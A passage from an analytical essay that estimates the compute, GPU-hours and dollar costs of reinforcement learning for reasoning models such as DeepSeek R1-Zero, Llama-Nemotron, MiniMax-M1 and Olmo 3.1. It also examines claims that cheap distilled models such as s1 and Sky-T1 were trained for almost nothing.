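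The same division would have shown that the January estimate was wrong if the GPU-hours had been available. To perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 101,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 170% of their 16-bit peak, or over 110% of the 8-bit peak that Erdil used. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so at least one input must be wrong. Incorrect inputs can also give a plausible utilization. The sixteenfold misreading, for example, gives about 28%, which is plausible for an ordinary pre-training run.

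Erdil's dollar estimate for R1-Zero was much closer than his FLOP estimate. He put the cost at about $1 million, roughly five times the disclosed $202,000. He had overestimated the FLOP count about a hundredfold and the chips' efficiency about twentyfold, and the errors largely cancelled. He had dismissed a utilization of around 5% as unrealistically low, but the real figure was probably even lower.

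The $1 million estimate was a fair guess at the price of R1's reasoning training, and it correctly suggested that the training was cheap. But later work also used the estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP to measure how far reasoning training had already scaled. In 2025, Epoch AI used it as one of two examples of reasoning runs above 10^23 FLOP in an analysis of how much further such training could grow. Since R1-Zero's training compute was near 10^22 FLOP, there was more room for growth than that analysis supposed, at least in FLOP.

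### Two different shares of pre-training

The reinforcement learning share also depends heavily on the unit. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2,664,000 GPU-hours. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning therefore amounted to:

- 0.2% of pre-training in FLOP, assuming 4,000 tokens per rollout;
- 3.8% of pre-training in GPU-hours, and also in dollars, since the hourly price is the same.

Epoch AI had put the share at about 20%, based on the January estimate. That figure is about a hundred times too high when measured in FLOP and five times too high when measured in GPU-hours.

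The two shares differ by a factor of about twenty because the chips were about twenty times busier during pre-training. Measured against the 16-bit peak, V3's pre-training reached a utilization of about 34%, compared with 1.7% for R1-Zero. (Erdil's 23% for V3 uses the higher 8-bit peak.) In general:

share in GPU-hours = share in FLOP × (pre-training utilization / reinforcement learning utilization)

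Both utilizations must be measured against the same peak speed. The share in GPU-hours is better for questions about money or how long a cluster was occupied. The share in FLOP better measures how much computation went into learning. A developer who writes faster software can change the share in GPU-hours without changing the share in FLOP.

### Why the chips do so little arithmetic

Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and chips sit idle while the longest answers finish. We can use R1-Zero's settings to roughly estimate how much chip time this waiting could have wasted.

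Erdil noted that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second per request. At that speed, a 4,000-token answer takes 80 seconds, and one that reaches the original limit of 32,768 tokens takes eleven minutes. Each round generated 8,192 answers, so at least one probably reached the limit in most rounds. If that happened in all 650 rounds, and the updates waited for it each time, generating the longest answers would have taken about 143 of the run's roughly 198 hours. Most of the chips would have had few answers left to work on for much of that time.

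The real delay was probably shorter. *DeepSeek-R1* describes having the model draft some tokens ahead and then verify them, which DeepSeek used to finish the longest answers sooner. DeepSeek also put copies of the busiest expert blocks on several chips so that no single chip held up the rest. Even so, waiting on this scale would largely explain a utilization of 2 or 3%.

Switching between phases also takes time. After generating answers and again after scoring them, DeepSeek moved the models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next phase. Running the model's code against tests is slow too, though it doesn't need an AI chip. DeepSeek avoided most of that delay by checking some answers while others were still being written.

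Models other than DeepSeek's also produce answers of uneven length. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which wrong answers lengthened faster than correct ones, partly because the reward encouraged the model to think for longer when it was wrong. The report suggests discarding answers far above the median length to make training more efficient.

### Llama-Nemotron Ultra

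Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra has 253 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning took about 140,000 H100-hours, which would cost $280,000 at $2 per hour, nearly the same as the total in the R1 table. Nvidia used 576 chips, so the run lasted about ten days. Each round had 72 questions with 16 rollouts each, but Nvidia gives neither the number of rounds nor the average rollout length, which rules out counting tokens directly.

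Epoch AI therefore started from the GPU-hours. It assumed a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilization of 30%:

140,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

It rounds this to about 10^23, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B. It also warns that utilization during reinforcement learning may differ from the 30–40% typical of large-scale training.

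The generation speed that Nvidia reports suggests that a utilization of 30% is too high. Nvidia gives a peak of, in effect, 32 tokens per second per GPU per prompt, but does not define the unit further. The 576 chips worked in 72 groups of eight, with one group for each question. If the figure means that each of a question's 16 answers grew by 32 tokens per second, a group produced 512 tokens per second, or 64 per chip. Generating at this peak speed for all 140,000 chip-hours, with no time for updates, the chips would have produced about 32 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, generating and training on them would take 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than half of Epoch AI's figure and implies a utilization of about 13%. If instead each chip contributed 32 tokens per second to its question, the total would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP and the utilization about 6.5%.

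Either way, the real number should be lower, because the updates took time and no run stays at peak speed. This inference points in the same direction as the correction for R1-Zero, but it is weaker because it depends on an unclear unit.

*Llama-Nemotron* contains two further pitfalls for this method. Nvidia generated rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic but performed the updates in 16-bit, so no single peak speed is correct for the whole run. The 8-bit arithmetic, together with the memory it freed, made generation 1.8 times faster. Nvidia also reports more than 90% "utilization of the GPUs", but this is in a passage about fitting the model into memory and probably refers to how much of the memory was in use. Using 90% in the formula would give 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times what even the more generous reading of the generation speed allows.

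The 140,000 hours also exclude Nvidia's separate, shorter reinforcement learning runs for following instructions and for general helpfulness. They exclude the work of filtering out easy questions, too. Nvidia had a smaller model answer every question eight times and threw out those that the model got right at least three quarters of the time, but it does not say how many GPU-hours this took.

### Phi-4-reasoning-plus

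Microsoft's run is small enough to count by hand. Its 14-billion-parameter model went through 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts of each. Epoch AI assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, the visual midpoint of a plot of answer lengths, and calculated:

- 90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 = about 460 million tokens;
- 460 million × 14 billion × 6 = about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

The factor of 6 covers training on the rollouts but not generating them. A factor of 8, used in the R1 estimate, includes generation and raises the total to 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Both totals are below Epoch AI's ceiling of 10^20. That ceiling is fairly safe because Microsoft cut answers off at 31,744 tokens. Even if every answer had reached that limit, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^20, less than twice the ceiling.

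This reinforcement learning produced Phi-4-reasoning-plus, although Epoch AI attributes it to Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by supervised fine-tuning alone, on 16 billion tokens of examples. That took about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule, some 25 times as much as the reinforcement learning that followed. Counting only the reinforcement learning would therefore miss most of the compute Microsoft used to teach Phi-4-reasoning-plus to reason.

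*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* plots results for 125 steps, but Microsoft chose the version at step 90 because it scored best on AIME 2024. Counting the 35 discarded steps adds almost 40% to the compute estimate.

Microsoft states that it used 32 H100s but not how long it used them, so neither the utilization nor the cost can be calculated. At a utilization of 5%, 5 × 10^19 FLOP would take about 290 GPU-hours, or nine hours on those chips. This would cost less than $600. At 1%, it would take nearly two days and cost about $2,900.

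### Turning FLOP into dollars

The two utilization ranges that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text of their spending study and 1–10% in its appendix, lead to very different costs. They support neither range with measurements from an actual run. At a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and $2 per GPU-hour, the costs are:

| Utilization | R1-Zero, at 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP | A run of 10^24 FLOP |
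|---|---|---|
| 20% (top of the range in the text) | $18,000 | $2.8 million |
| 10% (top of the range in the appendix) | $35,000 | $5.6 million |
| 5% (bottom of the range in the text) | $70,000 | $11 million |
| 1% (bottom of the range in the appendix) | $350,000 | $56 million |

Using the appendix's range instead of the text's doubles the lowest cost estimate and multiplies the highest by five. In the appendix, the ends of the range are the 10th and 90th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, so the median is their geometric mean, about 3.2%. If the text's range is read the same way, its median is 10%, and switching to the appendix's range roughly triples the central cost estimate.

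We can test these estimates against R1-Zero, whose known GPU-hours cost $202,000 at this price. That figure is within the appendix's range of $35,000 to $350,000 but well above the text's range of $18,000 to $70,000. Longer answers could in principle explain the difference, but they would have to average about 11,500 tokens over the whole run. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens up to step 8,200, as Erdil read from the plot, they would have had to average nearly 40,000 after that.

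One run isn't enough to set a utilization range for the whole industry. Shorter answers raise utilization, and developers have strong reasons to improve their software as reinforcement learning takes up more of their budgets. But for a run with long answers and no reported utilization, 1–10% is the safer assumption.

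## How much compute reasoning training has taken across models

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as its base model's pre-training. This percentage allows a rough comparison between models of different sizes, and a few other developers have published enough to calculate it. Most of them report chip time, so the percentages below are based on GPU-hours unless marked otherwise.

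### The rise at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published post-training figures for three models with the same 37 billion active parameters, so model size can't explain the differences between them. V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours in late 2024, or 0.2% of the GPU-hours used for its pre-training. R1 followed a month later and took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5%, including R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the post-training budget for the December 2025 model was more than 10% of the pre-training cost.

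DeepSeek makes the 10% claim twice, once about post-training as a whole and once about reinforcement learning alone, and gives no GPU-hours for either. It is also unclear which pre-training DeepSeek means, though V3's original pre-training is much more plausible. In that case, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000 at $2 per hour. The alternative is the continued pre-training on another 946 billion tokens that DeepSeek did before post-training V3.2. At V3's training speed of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, that would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, and 10% of it would be 17,000. This is a sixth of what R1-Zero used and seems too little for a recipe whose last stage alone ran for thousands of steps.

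DeepSeek spread that budget over many runs. It trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logic and three kinds of agent task, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The specialists generated fine-tuning data for a single final model, which DeepSeek then trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek argued that other open models were weak on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training, and it reported that its own scores kept rising as it used more.

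The series can't be extended to the next generation because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives no total for post-training in GPU-hours, FLOP or dollars. It does report that the larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, its pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's.

The share is also harder to define for V4. DeepSeek still trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, but it replaced the final reinforcement learning stage with "on-policy distillation", in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten specialists. Passing each answer through one specialist of the same size adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 8. The stage therefore takes more compute per token than simple reinforcement learning, but it has no verifiable reward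 and a strict count of reinforcement learning would leave it out.

### Disclosures by other open developers

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the model's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, which cost $534,700 to rent. That is 258,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times R1-Zero's total. The implied price of $2.07 per GPU-hour is close to the usual assumption of $2, so the reported time and cost are consistent with each other.

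The advertised $534,700 excludes the much larger expense of continued pre-training. Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained an earlier model on another 7.5 trillion tokens to strengthen its reasoning, and raised the share of science, code, books and reasoning-related text to 70%. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so this took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed of V3's pre-training, it would have taken 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.4 million, more than six times the advertised sum.

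MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning was about 15% of this continued pre-training, and the share would be lower if the original pre-training of the earlier model were included. The share is also lower when measured in FLOP. If utilization was 1–10%, the range that best fitted R1-Zero, the reinforcement learning took between 9 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% to 4.5% of the continued pre-training.

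*Olmo 3* gives the days and chip counts for each stage of training Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model. The main pre-training run took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and 35 days on 1,024, and two later stages took another 2.5 days on 1,024, for a total of 1.04 million GPU-hours. After releasing the model, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. This extension alone took 113,000 GPU-hours, equal to 11% of the pre-training total.

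The reinforcement learning before the extension lasted about five days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Even if it had used all of them, the total including the extension would be about 236,000 GPU-hours, so the full share is between 11% and 23%. Ai2 also puts the cost of the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first reasoning model at $2.75 million. The later extension would add about $226,000 at the same price.

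Total compute is much harder to estimate from a chip count without a duration. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200s, a later version of the H100 with more memory. All 512 chips would use about 12,300 GPU-hours a day, so the total for two months would be more than eight times the total for a week. The researchers' company, Prime Intellect, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which Z.ai had pre-trained, so calculating reinforcement learning's share of total training compute would also require Z.ai's figures.

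Reinforcement learning can still be a small part of training a reasoning model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) describes a model for Indian languages and lists the GPU-hours for each stage that led to the released version. Continued pre-training took about 35,000 H200-hours, supervised fine-tuning 17,205, and reinforcement learning 763, which would cost about $1,500 at $2 per hour. Reinforcement learning therefore used less than a twentieth as much chip time as supervised fine-tuning and 2.2% as much as continued pre-training. The latter percentage would be far lower if the original base model's training were included. The listed hours exclude discarded runs, retries and tests.

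### Grok 4's launch chart

The highest reported share of compute used for reasoning training comes from a chart that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. In the chart, reinforcement learning compute looked about as large as pre-training compute. The chart had no labelled scale, so it is unclear what the bars measure, although their sizes can be compared.

The missing unit matters as much here as it did for R1-Zero. Suppose the chips did ten times as many FLOP per hour during pre-training as during reinforcement learning. If the equal bars measure GPU-hours, reinforcement learning would have used only about 10% as many FLOP as pre-training. If they measure FLOP, it would have occupied the chips for ten times as long.

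A footnote in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If that covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the bars show chip time, reinforcement learning cost about $250 million, nearly 500 times what MiniMax reported. A month before Grok 4's launch, Patel and AJ (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that AI companies were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. Either xAI was unusual or spending was rising very quickly, but we can't tell which from an unlabelled chart.

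### The models compared

The table adds the two models whose compute the previous section worked out, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Pre-training | Share and unit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 5,000 GPU-hours, including fine-tuning | 2.66 million GPU-hours | 0.2%, GPU-hours | Disclosed |
| R1-Zero (2025) | 101,000 GPU-hours | 2.66 million GPU-hours | 3.8%, GPU-hours; about 0.2%, FLOP | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated from settings |
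| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 GPU-hours | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | under 0.4%, FLOP | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated by outsiders |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (2025) | about 5 × 10^19 FLOP | over 4 × 10^23 FLOP, implied by the share | under 0.01%, FLOP | Estimated by outsiders from settings |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | 258,000 GPU-hours | about 1.7 million GPU-hours, continued pre-training only | at most about 15%, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning disclosed, pre-training estimated from tokens |
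| Grok 4 (2025) | similar to pre-training | no figure on the chart | about 100%, unit unknown | Read off an unlabelled chart |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | up to 512 H200s | by Z.ai | unknown | Chip count only |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | over 266,000 GPU-hours | 2.66 million GPU-hours for V3 | over 10%, probably GPU-hours | Share disclosed, hours inferred |
| Olmo 3.1 Think (2025) | 113,000 to 236,000 GPU-hours | 1.04 million GPU-hours | 11–23%, GPU-hours | Calculated from disclosed days and chips |
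| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | no total in the description of post-training | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | unknown | Pre-training calculated from tokens |
| Indian-language model (2026) | 763 GPU-hours | 35,000 GPU-hours, continued pre-training only | at most 2.2%, GPU-hours | Disclosed |

The shares run from less than 0.01% to about 100%, but much of that spread comes from differences in the units used and the training stages counted. The absolute amounts are closer together: R1-Zero, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, MiniMax-M1 and Olmo 3.1 Think took between about 100,000 and 260,000 GPU-hours, and the lower bound for DeepSeek-V3.2 is just above that range. At $2 per GPU-hour, a serious reinforcement learning run by an open developer in 2025 cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

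Since these runs are similar in size, reasoning training's share of compute depends largely on the base model. Nvidia used more GPU-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra than Ai2 used for the Olmo 3.1 extension, but its share was about 0.5%, while Ai2's was at least 11%. This is because Ultra's original base model, Llama 3.1 405B, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, or about 28 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization. A high share can mean that a developer did a lot of reinforcement learning or that it started from a base model that took little compute to pre-train.

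The table is evidence that reasoning training's share of compute rose during 2025 at one developer, DeepSeek, whose base model stayed nearly the same. Another open developer had also passed 10% by the end of that year, with Olmo 3.1 Think. The table has too few comparable entries for 2026 to show whether the rise continued.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Developers can also raise reasoning training's share of compute by shrinking pre-training, and OpenAI may have done this with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that the preceding model, GPT-4.5, trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which works out to 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours. Although the exact numbers are uncertain, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT, by contrast, had used about 100 times as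 much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pre-training compute needed to continue that trend at 10^27 FLOP.

According to Epoch AI, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until reasoning training arrived in late 2024. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, at a small fraction of the price. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could now match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

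In one illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training reaches the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training rises from 1% to 10% of the pre-training cost, although spending on it stays the same.

The factor of ten is a rough estimate that Epoch AI made from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The $200 million figure also looks low, because a footnote puts GPT-4.5's cost only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. A higher figure would change the dollar amounts in the illustration but not the shares.

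Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, though that would seem the obvious way to get an even better model. Reasoning training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and suitable problems, which take time to design and collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it would be cheaper to serve, though it could have got one by distilling a larger model.

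GPT-5 may have cost more to develop even though its final training was cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, was about $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. If this account is right, OpenAI couldn't simply shift compute from pre-training to post-training. It could cut pre-training immediately, but it could expand post-training only as fast as it found training methods that worked and good problems to train on.

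The savings also shrink as post-training grows relative to pre-training. If s is post-training compute divided by pre-training compute, tripling post-training compute raises the total by 2s/(1 + s). That adds 2% when s is 1%, 18% when s is 10%, and 100% when the two are equal. For this reason, Epoch AI expected post-training compute to grow faster than pre-training compute for not much more than another year, and expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. It made that forecast a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the forecast is not evidence of how much compute OpenAI used for that model.

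### What pushes the share up

Longer rollouts are the most direct cause of the growth in compute. R1-Zero's answers could be at most 65,536 tokens, whereas DeepSeek built V4's reinforcement learning system to handle sequences of a million tokens. By the 8-FLOP rule, a million-token rollout on V4-Pro takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP before counting attention, over 300 times as much as a 4,000-token answer from R1-Zero.

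New attention designs offset part of this. MiniMax calculated that M1 needs about a quarter of R1's FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. In V3.2, each token attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens, although a small component still scans the whole text to choose them. Developers can use such savings to let models think for longer. DeepSeek trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker length penalty, and it averaged 77,000 tokens per problem on the Codeforces programming benchmark, compared with 42,000 for the standard V3.2.

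Agent tasks take more chip time than their token counts suggest, because the model must wait while a program runs or a web page loads. Patel and AJ note that computer-use tasks often last for several hours. Most of the simulated environments run on ordinary processors, so counts of GPU-hours leave them out. *DeepSeek-V4* describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, isolated environments where the model can safely run code. It also describes saving every token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted rollout can resume. Starting again would waste compute and bias the training towards short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption.

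Preparing the environments takes compute too. For V3.2, DeepSeek collected about 85,000 agent tasks, many with the help of its own models. For one group, a model invented the tasks and wrote the tools and checking programs for them, and DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. Testing those tasks alone could have taken up to 440,000 rollouts, a twelfth of the number in R1-Zero's training run. The reported share can depend on whether a developer counts such work as reinforcement learning, data preparation or research.

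Repeated training also adds to the compute. Ai2 extended its best run from about five days to 26, and DeepSeek now trains a specialist model for each domain before merging them. For V4, it also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. A cost report that covers only the last run would leave out most of this training.

Better software has the opposite effect. Ai2 says improvements to its system made reinforcement learning four times faster. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, MiniMax's new algorithm matched an established one in half the training steps. The amount of reinforcement learning can therefore increase greatly even if its share of GPU-hours stays constant.

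### Why the missing figures bias the table

Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most frontier developers had disclosed little about how they train reasoning models. The companies with the most compute are nearly absent from the table, and those that appear chose what to publish. MiniMax advertised a low cost as evidence of efficiency, while xAI showed a large bar on a chart to demonstrate scale. The table's typical values therefore reflect what developers wanted to publicize more than what the industry spends.

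Some open developers also needed less reinforcement learning because they fine-tuned their models on data generated by other models. Nvidia used data from R1 to train Llama-Nemotron, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini to train Phi-4-reasoning. A developer training the first model at a new level of ability has no stronger model to generate such data, so it probably needs more reinforcement learning.

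Both effects suggest that the table understates how much compute the largest developers use for reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the table overstates or understates reinforcement learning's share, because these developers also use far more compute for pre-training. V3.2's minimum of 266,000 GPU-hours is about 0.3% of even the low estimate for GPT-4.5. To reach the 10% that DeepSeek reported, OpenAI would have needed at least 8.6 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, more than thirty times V3.2's minimum.

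## Testing claims that a reasoning model was trained for almost nothing

Nvidia and Microsoft could keep their reinforcement learning short partly because they first fine-tuned on answers generated by other companies' models. In early 2025, several small groups relied much more heavily on such answers, or ran reinforcement learning on very small models, and reported training costs of between a few dollars and a few thousand for their reasoning models. These figures are probably accurate for the last step of training, but it is harder to establish how much of the models' ability came from that step and whether the tests could measure it.

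### Three distilled models

NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, a January 2025 post by a team at UC Berkeley, describes a model that cost less than $450 to train. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had not been trained to reason. They fine-tuned it on 17,000 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, after discarding solutions with wrong answers. The fine-tuning took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours at about $3 each.

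The score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, slightly above the 40.0% that NovaSky lists for o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1. NovaSky described the two models as on par. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1-preview was well ahead, 75.2% to 56.8%.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same starting model and only 1,000 examples, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the teacher. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about 7 GPU-hours, or about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. The score rose to 56.7% when, as the model answered, software suppressed the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which made the model continue and sometimes correct itself.

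The 7 GPU-hours don't include the work of choosing the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini write its reasoning for each. Two Qwen models attempted the questions so that the researchers could remove the easy ones, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts and sorted the questions by topic. Training on 1,000 randomly picked examples gave 36.7% on AIME. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, one more correct answer than training on the chosen 1,000, but took 394 GPU-hours.

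*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) again trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this time on only 817 examples, and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's R1 and several other models wrote some of the candidate solutions, and human experts wrote others. The paper emphasizes the number of examples rather than the price, but the price must have been small. Even if every example filled the 16,384-token limit, one pass through them would take about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or two H100-hours at 40% utilization.

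Here too, selecting the problems probably took more compute than the training. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used a model with 7 billion parameters to remove those it could solve in a few attempts. If there were 10 million problems and the model wrote 1,000 tokens for each, this filter alone would take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, over fifty times as much as one training pass through the final 817 problems. R1 and other strong models then attempted the remaining problems several times each.

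### Two small reinforcement learning runs

TinyZero has the lowest claimed cost of the projects based on reinforcement learning. The Tom's Hardware article *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* made it widely known. A Berkeley team led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student, applied the R1-Zero recipe to a base model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with only a prompt and a reward for correct answers, without a teacher. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target.

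Pan said that the model learned to check its own work and search through alternatives. This is good evidence that R1-Zero's training loop works on a small model and a narrow task. But skill at Countdown is weak evidence of skill at mathematics or programming in general, so $30 isn't the cost of reproducing R1's abilities.

Luo, Tan and colleagues gave DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, a harder test. They trained it on about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. The run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, which they priced at $4,500, or about $1.18 per hour. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

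The DeepScaleR team estimated that repeating R1's experiments directly would take at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for a model this small. Part of their eighteenfold saving in compute came from keeping answers short for the first 1,040 steps, then raising the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000 tokens. The rest came from the starting model, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs and which scored 28.8% on AIME 2024 before the team trained it further. DeepScaleR is a distilled model with some reinforcement learning on top. The 70,000-hour run might also have produced a better model, so the two compute figures may not be for equal results.

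| Result | Cost of the last training step | Training material | Starting model | Teacher | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | $450 (152 H100-hours) | 17,000 solutions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024: 43.3% |
| s1 | about $14 (7 H100-hours at $2) | 1,000 solutions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | AIME 2024: 50.0%, or 56.7% with "Wait" |
| LIMO | about two H100-hours per pass at most (estimate) | 817 solutions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1 and others | AIME 2024: 57.1% |
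| TinyZero | $30 | Countdown puzzles | a 3-billion-parameter base model | none | Countdown |
| DeepScaleR | $4,500 (3,800 A100-hours) | 40,000 problems with answers | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1, through the starting model | AIME 2024: 43.1% |

### How distillation moves cost to the teacher

A teacher model's first worked answer is expensive because someone had to train a model that could write it. Each further answer costs only the compute to generate it, and any number of student models can learn from the same text. A group that buys a thousand answers through a company's paid service pays very little of the teacher's training cost.

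DeepSeek's small reasoning models cost far less to train than the model that generated their training data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, about 4.3 billion tokens. One pass through this data with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. At 40% utilization, that is around 570 H100-hours, or $1,150. The teacher, R1, and its base model cost $5.87 million, including $10,000 for creating what was apparently the same data. If another group had trained the student, it could truthfully have reported a cost of little more than $1,000 per pass.

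How much of the teacher's ability the student keeps depends on the student's size and on the test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with its Qwen students:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
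| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's, but 36% on AIME. A group that wanted to advertise a cheap model could choose MATH-500 and make it look as though distillation loses little performance.

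Distillation also worked better than reinforcement learning alone at this size. DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model scored 72.6%, according to the history of the R1 project in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek concluded that small models trained this way might never match distilled ones. So the student's low training cost doesn't mean anybody could have reached the same score cheaply without a teacher.

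In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that distillation could get a company very close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute than its rivals, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. Models distilled from R1 seem to save several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute on MATH, but only a few-fold on GPQA. Olmo 3 outperformed comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but it combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and they do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require factual recall.

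These cases measure savings in different units, one in tokens and the other in parameters, which is one reason to treat "several-fold" as a rough guess. Epoch AI states in a footnote that the R1 students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text, which passes on less information per token. This discrepancy doesn't affect the students' scores, but it means they were achieved with a method that any customer of a reasoning model could use.

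The several-fold saving applies to everything a developer needs to build a broadly capable model. The $14 covers one short training step for a model that somebody else had pre-trained and that its developers judged on mathematics and science questions. Epoch AI also expects companies that rely on distillation to need their own reinforcement learning for a wide range of tasks. The owner of a teacher model can also restrict access to its best models, which would make cheap distillation from them impossible.

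Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At Nathan Lambert's assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens, roughly 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for the R1 students. Epoch AI doesn't tie the allegation to MiniMax-M1, so it doesn't show that M1's $534,700 training run depended on Claude. If the allegation is true, Anthropic bore some of the cost of developing MiniMax's models.

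### What the starting model already knew

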